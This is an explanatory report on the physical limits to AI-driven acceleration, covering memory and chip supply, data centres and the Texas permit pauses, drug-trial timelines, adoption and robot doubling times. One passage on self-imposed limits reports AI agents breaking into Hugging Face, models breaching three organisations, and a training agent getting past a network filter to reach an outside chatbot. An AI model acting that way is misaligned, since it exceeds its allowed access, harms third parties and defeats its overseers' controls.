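SK hynix (2026) expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 because the newest processes are difficult and new plants take a long time to build. The company says its HBM and ordinary memory (DRAM) are "effectively sold out" through 2029. This includes volumes that customers are still negotiating (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, 2026). Signed contracts cover a little over half of the company's capacity in 2027 and 2028.

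A company's forecast for 2030 deserves some caution when it is negotiating long contracts, because it gains if its customers expect scarcity. The present shortage is easier to verify. SK hynix's operating profit was 80% of its third-quarter revenue, which would be very difficult to achieve if buyers had alternatives.

Customers are also changing their products to use less memory. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reports that they want more than twice as much HBM as SK hynix can supply, and that some are switching from stacks of 12 chips to stacks of eight. The same number of memory chips then makes 50% more stacks, so customers can build more AI processors, each with less memory. Larger memory chips in the next generation should make up for much of the reduction in memory per processor.

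Memory will probably stay in short supply for a while, based on the growth forecasts in the same call. SK hynix expects cloud companies to raise their capital spending by more than 60% in 2027, but the DRAM market to grow by only about 25%. AI companies can get more than their share of that growth by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. The company also warned that new factories would add less output than expected for their cost, because HBM takes more production resources than ordinary memory.

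Packaging capacity looks less tight. Most leading AI chips depend on TSMC's CoWoS technology, which connects processors and HBM on a shared base. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that demand is strong and that TSMC promises enough capacity. TSMC may not keep that promise, but neither ASML nor SK hynix has made a similar one. Customers can also use Intel's competing technology, EMIB.

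### Data centres

Companies can build a data centre for AI chips much faster than a chip factory. Elon Musk's xAI says it turned a disused factory in Memphis into its first Colossus data centre in 122 days in 2024. Its successor, Colossus 2, is first in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of the largest operating AI data centres, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts. SpaceX, which now runs both sites, plans to spend $278 billion on them in 2027, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

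Other data-centre projects are late. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers had delayed data-centre capacity it was counting on. The cut is about 3% of the plan, so delays are not yet a serious limit for Microsoft.

### Grid connections and the Texas pause

A finished data centre still needs electricity, and the queue for it is longest where land and power have been cheap. By August 2026, companies in Texas had asked to connect an estimated 474 gigawatts, enough to supply about 500 data centres the size of Colossus 2 (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Most of these projects will probably never be built, but the grid operator, ERCOT, has to work out which ones are serious.

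On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on grid approvals for data centres until ERCOT had audited them. He described it as a pause on all new data centres, but KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026) explains that it covered much less. ERCOT said it could stop only connections of 75 megawatts or more. The pause therefore left out

- smaller data centres
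- data centres that would build their own power plants and not connect to ERCOT's grid
- parts of East Texas, the Panhandle and El Paso, which are outside that grid.

Abbott closed much of this gap on 21 September, when he told state agencies to stop issuing permits for data centres. The environmental regulator then paused all air and water permits for data centres, which even a site with its own gas plant would need. National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order had no fixed end date.

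The environmental regulator resumed its reviews in November, after learning that ERCOT had finished collecting information. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that the regulator soon issued an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre. The grid pause depended on the audit itself, which ERCOT was still working on in early December. ERCOT planned to finish by 10 December and present its findings a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

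Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium on data centres when she takes office in January. She wants it to last until legislators pass stricter laws.

### Turbines and transformers

A company that can't get a grid connection can build its own gas-fired power plant, but then it has to wait for turbines. In July, GE Vernova, one of the few makers of large gas turbines, had a backlog of 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Delivering that backlog evenly over five years would supply about 23 gigawatts a year, enough for 24 sites like Colossus 2. Data centres will get only some of it, since utilities are buying turbines too. Smaller engines, solar panels and batteries are usually available sooner, but they cost more or need more land.

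Both kinds of power supply need transformers, and the largest ones have recently taken two to four years to arrive. GE Vernova is buying Trench Group, which makes parts for electrical substations, for $9 billion. finanzen.at's *GE Vernova* (2026) describes the purchase as a way for the company to control more of its own supply. The purchase will help GE Vernova secure parts, but it does not create a new factory.

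### Finance

The four largest buyers of data-centre equipment raised their spending plans during 2026, as Fitzgerald's figures show.

| Company | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
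| Total | At least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

These companies and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only Microsoft's operations generated enough to cover its spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares, and Meta is considering $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

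Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, which would leave them about $163 billion short, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Investors may not keep funding this spending indefinitely. In the bank's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

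Some of the extra spending also adds no computing power. SK hynix's revenue more than quadrupled in a year, and its memory output can't have grown nearly that much, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices. While memory is in short supply, a buyer who offers more money mostly takes chips from other buyers.

Funding cuts can also shrink the supply chain much faster than new funding can expand it. If buyers cancelled their plans, ASML and SK hynix could stop building within months, but restarting would take years.

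### What if demand rose tenfold?

Suppose demand for AI chips rose tenfold in December 2026 and the buyers had the money. The table gives estimates of how quickly yearly output could rise in response, with today's output set to 1. The estimates are for chips like today's and assume no help from more capable AI.

| Time after the jump | Yearly output | Tightest link |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2 to 1.6 | HBM |
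| 2 years | 2 to 3 | HBM, and grid connections in some regions |
| 5 years | 4 to 6 | EUV machines, or electricity if the public resists |

The estimates depend on three assumptions. The first is that output was already going to grow by 45% a year, which is close to the growth of TSMC's sales and of ASML's EUV revenue in 2026. That gives the lower figures for six months and two years. TSMC could also use its phone-chip capacity for AI. Phones bring in 21% of its revenue and high-performance computing 68%, so switching that capacity to AI would raise output by another 31%. That gives the higher figures.

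The third assumption, about ASML, matters most after five years. If ASML's yearly output grew by 30% every year, the number of machines in use would rise from 350 to about 1,150, or 3.3 times as many. With the phone capacity as well, AI chip output could be 4.3 times today's. If AI chip output somehow continued to grow by 45% a year for all five years, it would reach 6.4 times today's, but chipmakers would then need to get much more out of each machine.

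In the first six months, customers would mostly receive chips that factories had already planned to make, because a batch takes three to five months to manufacture and every large memory plant is already busy. Reaching the upper figure would mean taking memory from phones and computers and putting less of it beside each AI processor. After two years, the factories now under construction would be open, but those ordered in response to the jump would only just have started. Five years is long enough to build more of everything, so whichever supplier had expanded least would then set the limit. ASML is the most likely candidate because no other company makes its machines.

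Better chips would make computing power grow faster than output. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar rises 35% a year. At that rate, with output growing 45% a year, the computing power delivered would nearly double every year and grow tenfold in about three and a half years.

### What very capable AI could shorten

A hypothetical chip factory shows where AI could save time. The table gives the length of each step in months if the machines arrive on schedule and officials raise no objections.

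| Step | Today | With very capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Design and permit applications | 6 | 1 |
| Construction | 15 | 12 |
| Installing and adjusting machines | 12 | 8 |
| First batches of chips | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 37 | 24 |

Even with AI doing almost all of the paperwork, a chip factory still takes two years to build. Better scheduling can keep construction crews from waiting for each other, and AI could help engineers find good machine settings with fewer test wafers. Concrete would still need weeks to harden, but this is a minor limit because builders can work elsewhere on the site in the meantime.

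AI could do more by raising the yield, the share of chips that work. In stacked memory, one bad connection can ruin a whole stack, so small improvements in each layer add up. If each of 12 layers has a 98% chance of success, 78% of stacks work. At 99.5% per layer, 94% do, so the same plant delivers 20% more working stacks. TSMC has less to gain where its yields are already good, because yield can't exceed 100%.

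More capable AI would not quickly give ASML a larger factory or its suppliers additional precision machine tools. Engineers could use AI to design simpler parts or find new suppliers, but someone would still have to make the tools that make the parts. Turbine makers face the same limit. Robots might eventually speed up this work.

Data centres also need public consent, which AI can do little to secure. ERCOT's survey had more than 250 questions and 95% of the projects answered it, so paperwork was not much of an obstacle. But by early December, only six of more than 400 projects had agreed to let ERCOT publish their individual answers. Residents objected to noise, pollution, water use and the effect on the grid. AI could help a company design a site that uses less water or brings its own power, which might win some people over, but a governor could still stop approving data centres that voters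 don't want.

### Why the tightest link keeps moving

In 2023, the main constraint was chip packaging. That September, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said the shortage was of CoWoS packaging capacity, not AI chips. By November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was more worried about having chips he couldn't plug in because there weren't enough buildings with power. A year later, the main complaint was about memory.

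The limit moves because a shortage pays for its own solution. Prices rise, suppliers expand and customers find ways to use less, until some other link becomes tighter. SK hynix expects cloud companies to more than double the electricity they have secured in 2027, while raising their spending by about 60%. If so, power may become less of a problem just as memory becomes more of one. (A memory company is not the best authority on electricity, and securing power on paper isn't the same as having it.)

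A severe shortage today is therefore weak evidence that a bottleneck will last. Better evidence is how long new capacity takes to build, how many companies could provide it and whether anyone else has to agree. By those tests, the bottleneck in EUV machines looks more durable than the one in packaging. Grid connections are harder to judge, because political decisions can close or reopen them within months, as happened with environmental permits in Texas.

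The industry has overcome every bottleneck so far, which is a good reason to expect recent growth to continue but a weaker reason to expect an industrial explosion, in which growth would become many times faster. The supply chain as a whole can stay slow even when no single shortage lasts, because spare capacity in packaging doesn't help much if memory takes three years to catch up.

Suppliers could build further ahead of demand if they were less afraid of being left with idle factories. Buyers are already taking on some of this risk; SK hynix's long-term contracts, for instance, include deposits from customers. A company convinced that an intelligence explosion was close might pay for new factories years in advance, but it would have to be convinced before the explosion began.

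### How this compares with a fast software explosion

A software explosion could go much faster than the growth of chips, data centres and power. In the example from Chan and colleagues, software becomes roughly 500 times better in 17 months. If the stock of AI chips doubled every year, as Davidson and colleagues estimate, it would be only 2.7 times as large by then. If the number of experiments had to grow in step with software, and each took as much computing power as before, research would need nearly 200 times as many chips as there were.

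New factories would do little to close that gap. It now takes about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist, so the stock would be 2.4 times as large after 17 months even if factories' output stayed constant. Expanding the supply chain would raise that only to 2.7 times.

A slower acceleration would give factories time to add many more chips. Over three years, the stock of chips would grow fourfold if output stayed constant and eightfold if the stock kept doubling every year. Over five years, it would grow sixfold or 32-fold. These figures ignore old chips that wear out. The models that hold the number of chips fixed are therefore a reasonable approximation for an explosion lasting a few months, but too pessimistic for one lasting several years.

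## How much would physical experiments, regulation and adoption slow other technologies?

Most technologies outside computing depend on work that nobody can do at a computer. Somebody has to test a new drug on patients, run a battery until it wears out, or convince a regulator that a reactor is safe. People who expect AI to transform these fields quickly think an enormous supply of research labour would make up for most of the delays.

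### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They illustrate this by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. On that timescale, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours.

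MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the growth of research labour. The number of human researchers rises by about 4% a year. When they wrote, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing 2.5-fold, so the number of AI workers could grow 25-fold a year. They think AI will likely do as much research as all human researchers together within two decades. Total research labour would then grow far faster than it ever has.

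The estimate of how much research it would take to make a century of progress in ten years uses the growth equation from the software loop, g = E^λ / A^β. For the whole economy, λ is set to 0.75 and β to 2.4, so 4% more researchers each year give annual productivity growth of 1.25%. To make progress ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It then has to grow by 40% a year, because ideas keep getting harder to find. After ten years, research effort would be 21.5 × 1.4^10, or roughly 600 times today's level.

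Even MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario far exceeds this. In it, training runs stop growing and there is no software explosion, but AI research effort still rises fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. By the equation, that would bring more than 300 years of progress. They then allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment by raising the required increase in research effort to 10,000-fold, but the projected increase is still about a thousand times larger.

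That allowance is a guess, and it assumes that more thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments. In a note, they consider a less favourable model, suggested by Trammell, in which each extra researcher adds less because experiments must be done in sequence. Progress then rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Multiplying effort by ten million raises productivity growth 13-fold, from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that their case is no longer clear under these assumptions.

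The less favourable model still implies a large acceleration. Research effort would take the whole decade to grow ten million-fold, so the decade would yield roughly 70 years of progress at today's pace. With β back at 2.4, it would yield roughly 35 years. However, neither version puts a hard limit on how quickly one experiment can follow another.

### Which fields would speed up most

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains where researchers can rely on reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics, computer science and computational biology. They expect smaller gains in particle physics and drug development. They argue that there could be a century of progress in a decade even if slow experiments kept medicine from advancing at all, because overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest. This argument supports their headline figure but also makes it less informative,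 since a patient waiting for a treatment would gain little from a century of progress in mathematics.

They also think AI could do a lot in the slower fields. It could reanalyse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought on choosing the most useful experiments to run. People could run more experiments at once with AI directing them, and robots could take over later.

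*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that an automated laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the results and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The laboratory's robots could mix and heat powders quickly, but its software was much worse at identifying what they had made.

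Delays are longer in energy. An AI system might design a better reactor in a week, but the developer would still need a site, a licence, specialised materials and years of construction. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, new supply chains and regulation take time.

### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks how much a task benefits from more intelligence when everything else stays the same. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines millions of AI systems that are cleverer than Nobel Prize winners and work 10 to 100 times as fast as people. He lists five things that would still limit them:

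- The outside world has its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and many experiments can't begin until another has finished.
- Some questions need data that nobody has. Particle physicists have many theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- People set limits through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
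- The laws of physics can't be broken.

Amodei expects these limits to hold AI back a lot at first and less over time, except for the laws of physics, which are absolute. AI might get around the others by, for example, inventing a laboratory test that replaces an experiment on live animals, or helping to build a particle accelerator that physicists need.

Amodei predicts that AI could bring the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He reasons that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, and often long after they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes. Amodei concludes that a much larger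 number of talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because too many animal experiments and new instruments would have to work first time.

The CRISPR example shows that at least some discoveries are delayed by the lack of an idea rather than the lack of an experiment. The number is less clear, since people remember the overlooked clue that led somewhere and forget the thousands that didn't. Amodei also cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which learned from more than 100,000 structures that scientists had measured over about five decades. It is good evidence of what AI can do with excellent data, but most of biology has no comparable data.

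### The path of a new drug

A company developing a drug usually chooses a target in the body, finds a molecule that affects it, and tests that molecule in the laboratory and on animals. Phase I trials then check safety and dose in a small group of people. Phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group.

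The trial and review times in the table are averages for 2011 to 2020 from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. *A Guide to In Silico Drug Design* gives 2.6 years from making the molecule to the first human test. That leaves 1.9 years for discovery if the whole path to phase I takes 4.5 years, the midpoint of the 3 to 6 years given in *AI in Drug Discovery*.

| Stage | Years today | Years if AI makes discovery instantaneous |
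|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and the molecule | 1.9 | 0 |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Phase I | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Phase II | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Phase III | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Review by the regulator | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Total | 15.0 | 13.1 |

If AI made drug discovery instantaneous, developing a drug would still take 13 years, so the whole process would be only about 1.15 times as fast. If AI also eliminated all the laboratory and animal tests, the drug would still need 10.5 years. Some estimates put discovery alone at four to five years, which would increase the time saved but leave the same 13 years.

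Amodei's forecast therefore depends on much shorter trials. He thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. More effective drugs do need smaller trials, since detecting an effect twice as large takes only about a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. He expects a very effective drug to take about a year from start to finish. A team could then try several drugs in succession within a decade, learning from each, whereas if each drug took 13 years, it wouldn't finish testing one.

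COVID-19 trials produced results unusually quickly because so many people were catching the disease. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease might need years of observation even if the drug worked perfectly. Amodei recognises this problem for drugs against ageing, and hopes that researchers will find early signs in the body that reliably predict the long-term result. But showing that those signs are reliable could itself take years.

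### How AI-discovered drugs have done

The best-documented example is rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that discovery took about 18 months, compared with the usual four to five years. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies* reports that it took about 30 months to get from finding the target to phase I.

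Insilico's drug rentosertib entered human trials in 2022 and has already spent longer in them than Insilico took to discover it. In a phase IIa trial with 71 patients, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after treatment, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but the trial was small. Insilico has since announced a phase III trial in China.

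As a group, AI-discovered drugs have so far beaten the historical success rate in phase I trials but not in phase II. According to *Redefining drug discovery*, 21 of the 24 such molecules that had completed phase I by the end of 2023 succeeded, compared with a historical rate of 40% to 65%. In phase II, about 40% succeeded, which is no better than usual. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. Phase I mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and AI is good at designing molecules that do. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which depends on biology that AI can't yet predict much better than people can.

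Even the phase I advantage is uncertain. With only 24 molecules, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 97%. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* also reports an objection from Bender and colleagues that most of these programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

Several AI-discovered drugs have failed or disappointed. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes a Verge Genomics drug for the nerve disease ALS that did not get beyond an early trial. Recursion reported limited benefits from its drug REC-994, and Exscientia stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that the approach would not work well.

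No AI-discovered drug had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib, which beat an existing treatment in a phase III trial (BioWorld, *Takeda’s zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*). The FDA's decision is expected in mid-March (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026). Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is debatable, because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

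AI could help most by making fewer drugs fail. By the FDA's rough figures, 70% of drugs pass phase I, 33% pass phase II and 25% to 30% pass phase III, for an overall success rate of about 6%. This is close to the 6.7% in Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024). If AI raised the phase I rate to 21 in 24 and changed nothing else, about 8% of drugs would succeed. If it also doubled the phase II rate, about 16% would. The same number of trials would then produce two and a half times as many new medicines, although each would take as long as before.

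### AI as a normal technology

A drug also has to reach patients, and most inventions spread much more slowly than medicines. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that because of this slow spread, AI will change the economy gradually, over decades. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, the decision to adopt those products, and their spread through society. Methods can improve within months, but products take longer because they have to be reliable, and organisations take longer still to change how they work.

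Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example of slow adoption is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even more caution where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two thirds of cases when independent researchers tested it.

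Counting users can overstate adoption. In 2024, about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI is already spreading faster than institutions would like, because doctors, lawyers and programmers use it without waiting for their employers to reorganise. An AI system that can do a whole job would also need less reorganisation than a motor does, since it could learn to use existing tools and procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a hospital still has to decide whether to trust the system and who is responsible for its mistakes.

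The two groups later found that they disagreed less than it had seemed. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until it can do nearly all cognitive work. They also agreed that such an AI would not be normal if it arrived and came into use soon. Much of the dispute is therefore about when that will happen and how well success on tests predicts it.

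Slow adoption is a weaker objection to an early software explosion, because AI companies can use their own research agents without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. The best AI could therefore get far ahead of the AI in ordinary use.

### How many firms use AI

The share of US businesses telling the Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate, six percentage points a year, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years. This is only a rough estimate, because new technologies often spread faster once they are established.

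In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Similarly, extra code has led to few extra software releases. Both findings suggest that companies can use much more AI before they get much more out of it. The gains could still come later, as they did for factories that adopted electric motors.

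### Limits that people choose

People can change laws and procedures in a way they can't change a cell's growth rate. In 2020, the FDA's advisers met to consider the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this was partly because the agency must give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Drugs that receive accelerated approval complete their trials about three years sooner than others. That saving would cut the 13.1 years in the drug example to about ten.

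Some rules do more than cause delay. A phase III trial can reveal that a promising drug is useless or harmful when doctors might otherwise have given it to millions of people. Better AI could make some tests unnecessary by predicting their results, but regulators would first need evidence that the predictions were accurate. Amodei counts nuclear power and supersonic flight among the technologies that regulation or misplaced fear has held back. Their histories show that such limits may last for decades if enough people want to keep them, even though people could remove them at any time.

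AI companies have recently chosen to limit themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the training that prepared its latest models for release, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, and began to release GPT-6 Astra six days after that date.

Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It later said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Despite these measures, Anthropic finished the new models that METR counted in its estimate of the company's acceleration.

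OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its instructions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

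A pause that lasts until a safety problem is solved could delay progress much more than a pause of fixed length, especially if nobody knows how to solve the problem. If an acceleration made progress ten times as fast as today, a two-week pause would give up as much progress as we now make in 20 weeks, and a rival that kept going could gain a large lead.

Competition already affects what companies are willing to promise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate and said it would not pause without a significant lead, as Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reports. In September, Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing. President Trump said the US would not slow down.

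A law could remove some of this pressure by binding every company in a country at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest compulsory safety tests before release as one way to slow the fastest period of progress. They add that such rules would probably need an international agreement, because otherwise countries that ignored them could gain an advantage.

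## How fast could robots and factories multiply?

Industry can build more machines but not more workers, so it grows only as fast as it can find people to run the machines or make workers more productive. Robots that could do all physical work, including building more robots, would remove this limit. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, estimate that such robots and their factories could at first double about once a year, and eventually every few days or weeks. They call the paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

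### From AI-directed workers to nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar divide an industrial explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. A worker might wear a phone with a camera and microphone so that an AI system could follow the job and give advice. AI could also use the recordings to improve how the whole factory runs, and change the plan when one crew falls behind. This stage needs no new robots, so it could start soon after AI becomes good enough at planning and advising. The table shows how Davidson and Hadshar arrive at a roughly tenfold rise in physical output.

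| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 times | The top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | A guess at how many office workers would move to physical work |
| Together | About 10 times | |

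The multiplication probably counts some gains twice, because the best firms owe part of their lead to better workers. It also leaves out equipment, even though doubling the number of steelworkers can't double the output of a furnace that is already full.

In the second stage, robots take over the physical work. Factories would make parts for machines, which would make parts for other machines, until the system as a whole could reproduce everything in it, without any single robot having to copy itself. Many of the first robots might be humanoid, because most equipment is built for people, but later ones could take whatever shape suited the job.

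The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things. In the most ambitious version, they build atom by atom. Davidson and Hadshar expect small machines to copy themselves faster because small organisms do. In good conditions, a population of rats can double in about six weeks, fruit flies in days and some bacteria in hours. One reason is that a small object has more surface relative to its volume, so it can absorb materials faster. Bacteria may be too simple to build a complex economy, so Davidson and Hadshar base their limit of days or weeks on animals with brains.

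Fruit flies show that something with a brain can copy itself within days, but they make only more flies, from food that other organisms have produced. The machines in this stage would also have to make every other machine in the economy, starting from raw materials. Davidson and Hadshar accept that flies may be too limited a model. This is the most speculative part of their paper, and the first two stages don't depend on it.

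### How to calculate a doubling time

A robot can't build another robot without machine tools, a building and a power supply. The time a stock of robots needs to double therefore depends on the cost of this supporting capital as well as of the robots:

doubling time = cost of a robot and its supporting capital / value of the new equipment they make each year

Suppose a robot costs $30,000 and works with $270,000 worth of supporting capital. Suppose also that it makes $200,000 worth of new robots and equipment a year, after deducting the cost of materials, energy and repairs. It would take 1.5 years to make a copy of itself and everything it works with. If each new piece of equipment went to work as soon as it was finished, growth would compound and the stock of robots and equipment would double in about one year (1.5 × ln 2).

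In this example, halving the robot's price would shorten the doubling time by only 5%, because the robot is a small part of the total cost. But if each robot cost $300,000, the doubling time would be almost twice as long.

Davidson and Hadshar apply the formula to American manufacturing, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. That gives a doubling time of just over two years. They think AI could make this equipment two to four times as productive, which lowers their estimate to a year or less. That estimate depends on a productivity gain that nobody has yet measured.

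Their second calculation starts from how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction, about five months. They lengthen this to one to two years, partly because the robots would also have to build factories, then halve it because AI would replace the human thinking that now goes into making robots. They trust this method less. They also conclude "a few years" at the end of the appendix, but about a year in the main text.

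The doubling time would shorten as manufacturers gained experience. In most of the industries Davidson and Hadshar looked at, costs halve after production doubles one to ten times. They expect one to five doublings for robots. If the first doubling took a year and costs halved every three doublings, each doubling would take 79% as long as the one before. The number of robots would then grow a thousandfold in about 4.4 years, compared with ten years if the doubling time stayed at one year.

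### What the records of American industry imply

The AI Frontiers article *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure from much more detailed data. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this method in the 1930s, and the mathematician John von Neumann later worked out how to find the fastest rate at which an economy described this way could grow.

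The calculation is easiest to follow with a single industry. Suppose it produces $100 worth of goods a year, uses up $40 worth as materials and needs another $10 worth to replace worn-out equipment. That leaves $50 worth to add to its capital. If it needs $90 worth of capital to produce $100 a year, it can grow by 50/90, or about 56%, a year. With many industries, the equation becomes:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx

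Here x lists the output of every industry, A the materials each industry needs, D the replacements for worn-out equipment and K the capital, while g is the growth rate. Binder looks for the mix of industries that allows the largest g when the economy reinvests everything it makes. He replaces human workers with robots and computers, but otherwise keeps the production methods of 2017.

His technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the costs and delays one at a time. Each row of the table includes everything in the rows above it.

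| What the calculation includes | Doubling time with today's use of equipment | Doubling time with factories staffed day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

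Today's economy grows much more slowly than robots and factories could multiply, mainly because it consumes about four fifths of what it produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building more factories would be pointless without people to work in them. With robots to do the work, a company could reinvest nearly everything it produces.

Binder's estimate is not fully independent of Davidson and Hadshar's. They thank him for suggesting the manufacturing calculation, and he thanks Davidson for comments on his series. Both methods compare the value of equipment with the value of what it makes, so it isn't surprising that both give about a year. But Binder shows that the result holds when he examines the supply chain in much more detail, including the materials and machines each industry needs from the others.

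Binder considers his estimate conservative, because companies would change production methods designed around human workers. Later in the series, he allows for such changes and gets a doubling time of four to eight months. His article understates how much the cost of robots matters. He writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth, but in his technical series it lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

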